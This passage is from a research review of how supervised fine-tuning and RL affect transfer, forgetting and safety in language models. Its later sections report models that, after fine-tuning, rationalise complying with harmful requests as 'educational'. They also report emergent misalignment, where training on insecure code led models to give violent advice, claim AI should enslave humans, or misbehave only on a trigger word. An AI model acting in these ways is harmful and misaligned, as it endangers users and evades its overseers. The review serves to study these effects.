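| Human-written solutions, mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Model-written solutions, no long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Model-written solutions with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

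Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions lowered the coding score from 37.5 to 20.4 percent, while fine-tuning on model-written solutions to the same questions, without long reasoning, raised it to 40.3 percent. Two other base models showed the same pattern. Qwen3-8B's coding score fell from 29.1 to 7.9 percent with the human solutions and rose to 31.8 percent with the model-written ones.

This result is evidence about the quality of the solutions rather than human authorship itself. The human solutions were typically short, and some left out steps, while the model-written ones explained each step and had passed a check of the final answer. The experiment did not include careful human solutions or careless model-written ones.

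The trained models' responses support the explanation based on quality. Training on the human solutions cut the average AIME response from 3,900 tokens to about 950, as if the model had learned to skip steps, while training on the model-written solutions cut it only to about 3,500. Missing steps may have done more harm than wrong answers, since Kopiczko and colleagues found that long solutions with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. The model-written solutions could also have helped because they were more familiar to the model, having come from a larger model in the same family.

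Long reasoning helped most on hard problems, but the shorter model-written solutions were better for instruction following. Skills learned from programming also carried over to maths. Training on programming problems with long reasoning raised accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, from 14.7 to 60.3 percent, and coding accuracy to 66.9 percent.

The Countdown result is more surprising because the game involves only basic arithmetic. Training on it raised AIME accuracy to 41.7 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for training on varied maths problems without long reasoning. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned general procedures such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. Countdown is very similar to the card game in which SFT had seemed to produce only memorisation. The outcomes may differ partly because the earlier SFT examples had no working to imitate, but the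 two studies also used different models and tests.

Better procedures for searching and checking probably help a model with maths only if it already has some mathematical knowledge. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at maths to begin with, gained less than one point on either maths test from training on Countdown.

### Capable enough to benefit

Eight passes of training on the same long maths reasoning data had very different effects on Qwen3 base models of four sizes. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

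| Model | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science (GPQA) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| 4B | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| 8B | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| 14B | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The smallest model did not improve even at the maths it trained on. Its coding responses still averaged 28,900 tokens at the end of training, compared with 12,500 for the 14B model. In one example it repeated a check of the same three numbers dozens of times until it reached the token limit. Its MMLU-Pro score did rise, from 22.0 to 33.7 percent.

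The small model did better after training on shorter demonstrations. When trained on the model-written solutions without long reasoning, it scored 27.1 percent on science and 40.6 on IFEval. Imitating long reasoning seems to have made it worse at giving answers it could otherwise have produced.

Model size only roughly predicts capability, and recovery varied across model families. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved from 7.8 to 43.8 percent on coding after the maths training, a much larger gain than Qwen3-8B's. But its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 26.5 early in training and had only recovered to 42.3 by the end.

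### Weaker refusal of harmful requests

Long-reasoning SFT also made models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave three base models and their fine-tuned versions 300 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4.1 graded each response from 1 to 5, and a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack.

Attacks on Qwen3-14B succeeded 20.0 percent of the time before SFT, 23.3 percent after SFT on maths solutions without long reasoning, and 53.7 percent after SFT on the version with long reasoning. Both versions had the same questions and final solutions, so the reasoning traces caused most of the increase. Results for the other two models were similar.

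Before training, the models often answered harmful requests with a brief refusal. After long-reasoning SFT, they might begin with a warning, decide that the request could serve "educational purposes" and then provide the details. A search for typical phrases found this kind of self-justification in 6.3 percent of responses from the base model, 31.0 percent after training without long reasoning and 67.3 percent after training with it.

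Ren and colleagues suggest that this is also a form of transfer. Maths training rewards persistence through obstacles, and the model may come to treat its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle. The evidence for this mechanism is limited because counting phrases cannot establish why the model complied. All three models were base models without safety training, so the results do not measure how much a finished assistant would lose.

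### A comparison with RL

Ren and colleagues also ran RL on Qwen3-14B-Base with the same maths questions. They used GRPO, a method that samples several responses to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. SFT and RL used the same batch size, response length limit and number of updates. SFT scored higher than RL on every reasoning test, with 66.0 percent against 19.7 on AIME, 55.1 against 44.0 on coding and 63.3 against 51.2 on science. Results on general abilities were mixed. On IFEval, SFT scored 68.9, while two versions of RL with slightly different rewards scored 65.9 and 69.7.

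This does not show that SFT is generally better. The two methods had the same number of updates but not necessarily the same amount of computing, and SFT imitated full solutions from a stronger model, while RL learned only from scores on its own attempts. The RL run may also have been weak. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, GRPO raised the same base model to 55.7 percent on AIME 2024, using more maths problems and a different setup. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that SFT on a stronger model's responses can beat RL at reasoning in relatively small models, but still treats weaker generalisation as a problem for SFT and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the training data.

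### What survives of the original claim

After SFT on maths, a capable base model can carry skills over to coding and science if the demonstrations contain complete, long reasoning and training continues past the early dip in performance. The broad claim that SFT memorises therefore no longer holds. Short training runs, poor solutions in the demonstrations or a very small model can each make SFT appear to transfer less well than it can.

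The rule-change result still holds under the conditions Chu and colleagues tested, which were short expert answers, one fixed rule and continued training on a narrow task. Longer training is not an obvious remedy, because additional SFT made performance fall. A new subject and a changed rule also test different things. A model can use habits of checking and backtracking on a coding problem, but when a rule changes, it has to drop a habit that was right in every training example. A developer whose rules may change could vary them in the training data so that the model needs the stated rule to predict the answer, though Chu and colleagues did not test this.

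The evidence also partly supports the claim that RL transfers better than SFT. RL improved performance under every changed rule, and in the controlled maths experiment it raised scores on non-reasoning tests while a short run of SFT lowered them. But the gains in the card game were small and depended on repeated attempts, and the later comparison shows that a particular RL run can transfer less than good SFT.

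Whether SFT has to come before RL depends on the base model. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B needed SFT first to produce answers that could earn a reward, while both maths studies applied RL directly to Qwen3-14B-Base and improved it. It is still unclear whether long reasoning would keep models from failing when the rules change, because Ren and colleagues tested their Countdown models on other subjects but not on Countdown with different rules.

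## What training on one domain does to everything else

A developer who fine-tunes a model on legal documents will normally check whether it has improved at legal work, but finding out what else has changed is harder. The model may lose knowledge of other subjects, or retain it but behave differently with users, and a test that detects one change can miss the other.

### Counting losses and gains separately

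Researchers usually run the same benchmark before and after training and compare the scores, but this shows only the net change. If a model stops answering 15 of 100 questions correctly and starts answering 15 others correctly, its score stays the same, even though anyone who needed one of the first 15 answers is worse off.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, counting each answer that changed from right to wrong as forgetting and each that changed from wrong to right as a gain.

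Some of these changes are due to chance, because the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It gets 80 right before training and 70 after, having lost 15 of the original 80 and gained 5 others. Random guessing gives one right answer for every three wrong ones, so a model with 20 wrong answers before training probably got about 6.7 of its right answers by luck. Harmon and colleagues multiply 6.7 by 30 percent, the model's error rate after training, and attribute 2 of the 15 losses to chance, which leaves 13. By the same reasoning, chance accounts for 2 of the 5 gains, which leaves 3.

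In general, if accuracy is $a$ before training and $b$ after it, and each question has $k$ options, they subtract the same amount from the share of questions lost and the share gained:

$$\text{chance} = \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}$$

(The paper's own example has the same two scores and a raw loss of 10 percent. It gives the corrected loss as about 6 percent, but the formula gives 8.)

This correction may be too small. It assumes that after training the model will get 30 percent of those 6.7 questions wrong, its error rate on the whole test. If the model is still guessing on them, it will get three-quarters wrong, and chance would explain 5 of the losses instead of 2. The study's figures for both losses and gains could therefore be somewhat high.

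### Losses in widely used models

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 pairs of models, using 12 benchmarks that cover about 100 subjects and skills. The table shows some of the results as percentages of questions, after the correction for guessing.

| Model after training | Main training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.0 | 8.9 |
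| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | Long reasoning | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| s1.1 7B | Long reasoning, small dataset | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| s1.1 32B | Long reasoning, small dataset | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Long reasoning, large mixed dataset | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning about code | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Maths | 28.8 | 4.2 |

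The average score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by about a point, but its results changed on roughly one question in six. Averaging across subjects also obscures differences between them. After instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B got 7.3 percent of maths questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 19.3 percent right that it had previously missed. In the "culture" category, it lost 25.3 percent and gained 3.9 percent. That category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

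Larger models usually lost less. Small reasoning datasets changed little in either direction, while the effects of large ones varied widely. The breadth of the data may explain some of this variation. OpenThinker3 and the 7B Nemotron model both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the Nemotron model, which was trained only on code, lost twice as much. But the two models came from different developers, and their training also differed in length and settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

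Even the typical losses here are much smaller than earlier research had suggested. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on five narrow tasks in a row, from simplifying text to writing headlines. Their scores on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, fell as follows:

| Model | Before | After five tasks |
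|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 37.3 | 24.1 |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.3 | 29.9 |

Luo and colleagues found that larger models forgot more, the reverse of the later result. But the smallest BLOOMZ model started only two points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The trend with size may mostly reflect the models' starting scores, since all the BLOOMZ models ended close to 25 percent.

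Luo and colleagues also trained their models on one narrow task at a time, with no further training on anything else, whereas developers of general assistants usually mix many kinds of data. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA instruction-tuned on varied requests, kept more of its knowledge through the same five tasks than LLaMA did. Harmon and colleagues conclude that widely used training methods cause far less forgetting than the older experiments implied, though OpenMath2 shows that a specialized model can still lose a great deal.

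### Changes in how a model responds

Multiple-choice questions reveal little about how a model writes or handles a conversation. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) combined 28 existing benchmarks to measure these abilities as well as knowledge. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained each for one pass on either a legal or a medical dataset. The SFT datasets had 60,000 examples, half from the domain and half general.

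The team compared SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that discourages large changes by measuring the model's probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Relative to the starting models, scores fell by an average of 12.7 percent after SFT but about 2.5 percent after DPO. The difference remained when both methods used the same amount of data, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size.

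The average for SFT combines very different changes, as the results for legal data show:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Thede and colleagues caution that not every change is harmful. Shorter, plainer responses could improve a legal tool. One of the largest declines, 54.9 percent for Gemma, was in willingness to attempt tasks with missing information. *CapTrack* counts this as a loss, although declining such a task may be the right response. The 12.7 percent average therefore measures change, only part of which is lost ability.

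Other declines were clearly harmful. Llama's multilingual performance fell by up to 29.4 percent, and Gemma's knowledge and basic skills fell by 11.3 percent, mainly because of maths and code. Common tests can miss such losses. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on a broad knowledge test and on IFEval, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4 percent.

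The legal content was probably not the main cause of the losses. When the team trained the medium-sized models again on the same amount of general data from Tülu 3, some losses shrank and others grew, and neither dataset was consistently better. Including general examples alongside the legal ones also had mixed effects. A broad dataset evidently does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. The experiments did not vary the amount of data or the number of passes, which affected out-of-domain accuracy in Fesser and colleagues' biology models.

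Model size had no consistent effect either, except that smaller models became worse at citing the right sources. This differs from Harmon and colleagues' result, perhaps because *CapTrack* covers many habits that multiple-choice tests leave out. *CapTrack* also reports changes as relative percentages, which makes weaker models look less stable. A five-point drop is 10 percent of a score of 50 but about 6 percent of a score of 80.

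### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the training data contains none. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two assistants for one pass over ordinary instruction data. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the responses. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the most harmful grade.

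| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Databricks employees wrote the Dolly examples, so the problem also occurs with human-written data. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be helpful may conflict with it. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the effect worse. More passes over the data did not always make it worse, possibly because an overfitted model also becomes worse at carrying out harmful requests.

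Later studies found similar losses in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. Even DPO, the gentler method in *CapTrack*, lowered Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests by 7.1 percent. Ren and colleagues also found that compliance with harmful requests rose after long-reasoning SFT, although they started from base models without safety training.

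Medical fine-tuning can lower or raise a model's safety, depending on how developers train it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compares two medical models with their Qwen3 base models. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8B model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32B model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found declines in three medical model families but a consistent improvement in a fourth, UltraMedical. In a fifth, MedGemma, the effect depended on model size.

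The size of any one of these changes is uncertain. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly with apparently trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), the choice of benchmark and evaluator can also change the conclusion. The paper recommends measuring capability alongside safety, which would help identify models that seem safer only because they have become less capable.

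### Harmful answers after narrow training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a change they call emergent misalignment, first reported in 2025, in which a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. A model with weakened refusals, by contrast, mostly does harm when someone asks it to.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the responses contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none from the original model. Some answers gave violent advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

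Three controls narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code did not have the effect either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for a lesson, so the context mattered as well as the code. Emergent misalignment is also distinct from weakened refusal. A model trained not to refuse harmful requests complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code model typically still refused explicit harmful requests.

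Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for answers formatted as code, like those in the training data. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also became misaligned after training on insecure code, which suggests that the effect does not require earlier training as an assistant. This result is less clear, because the base model answered every question with code. The researchers therefore had to place the questions inside a programming task, where it is hard to distinguish a harmful answer from insecure code.

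Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found increases of 13.4 percentage points on its alignment benchmark and 23.1 points on a test of deception. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly at the largest sizes.

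The training data seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but Betley and colleagues list it among the models that other work has found to become misaligned after training on subtly harmful advice. They also cite a study of models with as few as 500 million parameters, in which training on bad medical, financial and sports advice produced misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. Most of this data came from other models. Training on incorrect human-written data has also caused broad misalignment, but those models tended to become incoherent too, which makes the result harder to interpret.

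### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters. Hiding a flaw from a user who asked for help implies bad intentions, and training on such responses may make the model act as if it had bad intentions elsewhere. This would explain why training on the same code was harmless when the user had asked for the flaw.

A related explanation is that the model already represents a harmful persona, and fine-tuning activates it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes evidence that separately trained models develop similar patterns of internal activity linked to misalignment, and that researchers can use these similarities to suppress misaligned behaviour across models. It is still unclear whether the same components produce this behaviour in each model.

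*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises another proposed explanation, that becoming generally misaligned is a more stable way to fit the examples, with a lower loss, than learning to misbehave only on the trained task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and was better aligned overall. This is consistent with the explanation, although a different method might still find such a model. They also found that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would later produce misaligned answers, as one would expect under the persona explanation.

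These explanations are compatible, since an existing persona could make the broad solution easy to learn. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that each is based on different data, models and training setups, so we can't use the existing results to choose between them. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. An explanation based on one general form of misalignment would need to account for that difference.

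### Abilities that are lost and abilities that are harder to reach

A lower score after fine-tuning can mean that the model has lost an ability, or only that the test prompt no longer brings it out. If a different prompt restores the score, that is strong evidence for the second explanation, because a prompt does not change the model's weights.

Harmon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers made by continuing pretraining on code, could respond to a plain question about a US president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Forgetting looked severe with plain questions and much milder when the prompt included worked examples. Similarly, the Nemotron code models sometimes put the answer inside Python code, or gave a number when the test required a letter, so some of their 17.7 percent loss is a change in format. Harmon and colleagues also cite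 Kotha and colleagues, who argued that fine-tuning biases a model's inference about which task it faces without erasing the underlying ability.

Worked examples do not always help. Luo and colleagues included five worked examples in their MMLU prompts, and LLaMA's score still fell to the level of guessing. The model may have lost the knowledge, or five examples may have been too few to bring it out.

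Recovery through more training is harder to interpret because the training may teach the ability again. In *CapTrack*, Llama's instruction following was 13.5 percent below its starting point after SFT, but only 1.7 percent below after subsequent DPO. Its coverage of relevant information went from 14.1 percent below to 4.8 percent above. Thede and colleagues note that padding or rigid response patterns could produce some of this apparent recovery. A stronger test would compare how quickly the model relearns an ability with how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time.

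Fine-tuning may also stop a model from refusing requests without removing its ability to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that triggers refusals. This would make refusals easy to weaken but also possible to restore, because the rest of what the model learned in safety training is still there.

Unwanted behaviour can persist in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that in Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, stopping training early removed emergent misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another. Betley and colleagues also produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular word, so a test without that word would have missed the misalignment.

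## Why imitating outside text makes a model forget

A model can usually learn a new task in several ways, and some change its existing behaviour far more than others. Suppose a model answers a question with A, B, C or D, and only B is wrong. The table shows its starting probabilities and two ways to reach full accuracy.

| Answer | Correct? | Base model | Drop the wrong answer | Imitate an annotator |
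|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.50 | 0.714 | 0 |
| B | No | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Yes | 0.15 | 0.214 | 0 |
| D | Yes | 0.05 | 0.071 | 1 |

Dropping B and rescaling the other answers gives a new model with a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from the base model. Imitating an annotator who always writes D gives the same accuracy but a divergence of 3.00 nats, because the base model rarely answered D.

These figures are KL(new‖base). The study below uses KL(base‖new), which is infinite for both new models because each gives zero probability to an answer the base model gave 30 percent of the time. Real models never give an answer exactly zero probability. If each new model kept 1 percent on every answer it had dropped, KL(base‖new) would be 0.78 nats for the first and 3.23 for the second.

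### Distance from the starting model and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that this distance largely determines how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. The "base" in their KL is the model that fine-tuning starts from, which for the language experiments was already an assistant. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

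For maths and chemistry, the researchers took SFT responses from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o and kept only those with correct final answers. The RL reward depended only on success or failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Longer or more aggressive training tends to improve the new skill more but also do more damage to old ones, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. At equal performance on the new task, RL left scores on old tasks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The difference was largest in maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

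To find out what predicted the losses, the researchers needed hundreds of training runs, so they built a toy version of the problem that took little compute. They trained a small network to label pictures of clothing and of handwritten digits. For digits, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at labeling clothing.

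On the digit task, forgetting followed the same curve for both RL and SFT when plotted against KL(base‖new), with an R² of 0.96. The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates. Changes in the toy network's weights or internal activity predicted forgetting much less well, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. But KL(new‖base) reached 0.93, so the experiment barely distinguishes between the two orders of KL divergence.

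RL and SFT differ in many ways besides distance, so a good fit alone does not show that distance causes forgetting. The toy task allowed a more direct test. For each picture, the team calculated the fully accurate distribution closest to the network's starting one, as in the "drop the wrong answer" column above, and drew SFT labels from it. Training still used the SFT loss and fixed labels, but the network forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting is caused by the distribution a model learns, not the algorithm used to train it.

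This test does not show that KL itself causes the harm, because closer labels also reduce other kinds of change. It would also be hard to repeat exactly with language models, which have too many possible correct responses to list.

### Why RL stays close

The worked example also explains why RL tends to find nearby solutions. Let $p$ be the model's starting distribution and $p(S)$ the total probability it gives to correct answers. Let $p_S$ be the result of dropping the wrong answers and rescaling. For any new distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

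$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_S) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. In the example it is $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36 nats, which is the least the model must change to become fully accurate. The other term is zero only if the correct answers keep their original proportions. The annotator's preference for D adds 2.64 nats to that term.

RL with a pass-or-fail reward repeatedly makes this kind of update. The model samples answers, and training raises the probability of the correct ones roughly in proportion to how often they came up. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the accurate solution with the smallest KL(new‖base). Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result.

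RL also differs from SFT in that it can lower the probability of wrong answers. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, the team compared four methods on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that trained only on the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also uses the wrong ones. An offline method that contrasted correct answers with wrong ones from another model behaved much like SFT. On-policy data therefore seems to matter more than training on wrong answers.

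### Forward and reverse KL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the model with its training target instead of its starting point. SFT minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target and $\pi$ is the model. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, towards a different target:

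$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The RL target is built from $\pi_0$, so it already contains the model's old preferences. In the four-answer example, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and $\beta = 0.25$, it gives B a probability below 1 percent and keeps A, C and D in their original proportions.

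When Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models, SFT caused more forgetting than RL. Researchers usually expect reverse KL to lose more variety, which would suggest the opposite result. Forward KL heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something in the target, so the model spreads its probability to cover the whole target. Reverse KL penalises the model for producing what the target lacks, so the model can settle on one peak, or mode, of the target and ignore the rest.

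In simulations of this conflict, one bell curve stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. A model that was itself a single bell curve had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. Once its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, and by 0.70 under reverse KL. Here SFT forgot slightly less, as the usual view predicts.

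The result was different for a model with two peaks, one covering the old knowledge and the other some distance from the new task. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first largely intact. Forward KL moved probability out of the old peak to cover the new data, and the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12 for the same gain on the new task. Chen and colleagues consider the two-peak case more realistic because language models already have many kinds of behaviour. Even in this case, the model trained with RL began to forget when they placed the new task far enough from the second peak.

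The mathematics of the two-peak model shows that the missing old data matters as much as the direction of the KL. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, let $w$ be the model's weight on old behaviour. If old and new outputs never overlap, training on new data alone gives a forward KL of

$$\ln \frac{1}{1-w} + \text{a term that does not depend on } w$$

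The first term falls from 1.39 nats when $w$ is 0.75 to 0.29 when $w$ is 0.25, and reaches zero when the old behaviour has gone. Training therefore keeps reducing $w$, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. Reverse KL avoids this in their analysis because its target includes the old behaviour. Forward KL would also keep that behaviour if the training data included it.

In the simulations, old and new behaviour share a single probability distribution, whereas a real language model has a separate distribution for each prompt. Raising the probability of one answer to a maths question therefore does not directly lower the probability of any answer to a law question. The two-peak model can explain why a language model drops its old ways of answering the new prompts, but not why its answers to other prompts change too.

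### Testing on-policy data in language models

Chen and colleagues also tested which part of RL protects real models from forgetting. They trained four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, and tested each on the tasks it had not trained on, plus maths and safety. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO hardly changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. *RL's Razor* also found low forgetting in RL without a KL penalty. The link between RL and reverse KL assumes a penalty, so it does not strictly apply to the runs without one.

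Next they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare each response with others to the same prompt. On Countdown, Qwen 2.5 7B gained 11.9 points with REINFORCE and lost nothing elsewhere, while with SFT it gained 10.4 points and lost 29.2 elsewhere. Models trained with REINFORCE often learned less than those trained with GRPO, but in most cases they forgot little. Both methods train the model on its own current responses.

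Training on responses from an earlier version of the model was not enough to prevent forgetting. In Self-SFT, the starting model wrote up to five correct responses to each prompt, and the team then trained it on them for two passes. The table compares Self-SFT with GRPO and with SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, followed by KL(base‖new).

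| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

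GRPO moved least and forgot least in every row, as the KL account predicts. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one that moved further forgot less in four of the six rows. Across all the models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27 percent of the variation, far less than in *RL's Razor*. Pooling the tasks may weaken the relationship, since their KL values are on very different scales.

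The Self-SFT result is also hard to reconcile with the ideal-label test. Keeping the starting model's correct responses amounts to sampling from the closest fully accurate distribution, yet the model ended far from where it began. This is probably because a handful of long responses cannot represent the whole distribution, so two passes taught the model those particular texts. In the toy task, by contrast, each answer was one of only ten labels. When Chen and colleagues had the Qwen models write new responses at the start of every pass, SFT caused little or no forgetting, so a model's own writing can apparently become outside text as training changes the model.

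### Confident conflicts

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, attribute most of the forgetting to particular tokens in the demonstrations, which the distance between whole models does not identify. At these tokens, which they call confident conflicts, the model gives a high probability to one token but the demonstration has another. In their illustration, the model confidently predicts "ball" for a picture, but the label is "truncated icosahedron". Even if the label is correct, training has to override a strong prediction.

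To find such tokens, they measured entropy as well as probability. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads it over many. Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.01. If one other token has the remaining 0.99, the entropy is 0.06 nats. If 99 other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 4.61 nats. SFT data contained a distinct cluster of tokens with both low probability and low entropy. The cluster was much less prominent in text the model had written itself, since a model rarely samples tokens to which it gives a low probability.

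The researchers excluded from the loss every token in the bottom 15 percent for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their general benchmarks. But the model also seems to learn some of what it needs from low-entropy tokens. When they instead excluded the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of probability, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 65.6 on maths, compared with 69.4 after ordinary SFT and 68.3 before fine-tuning.

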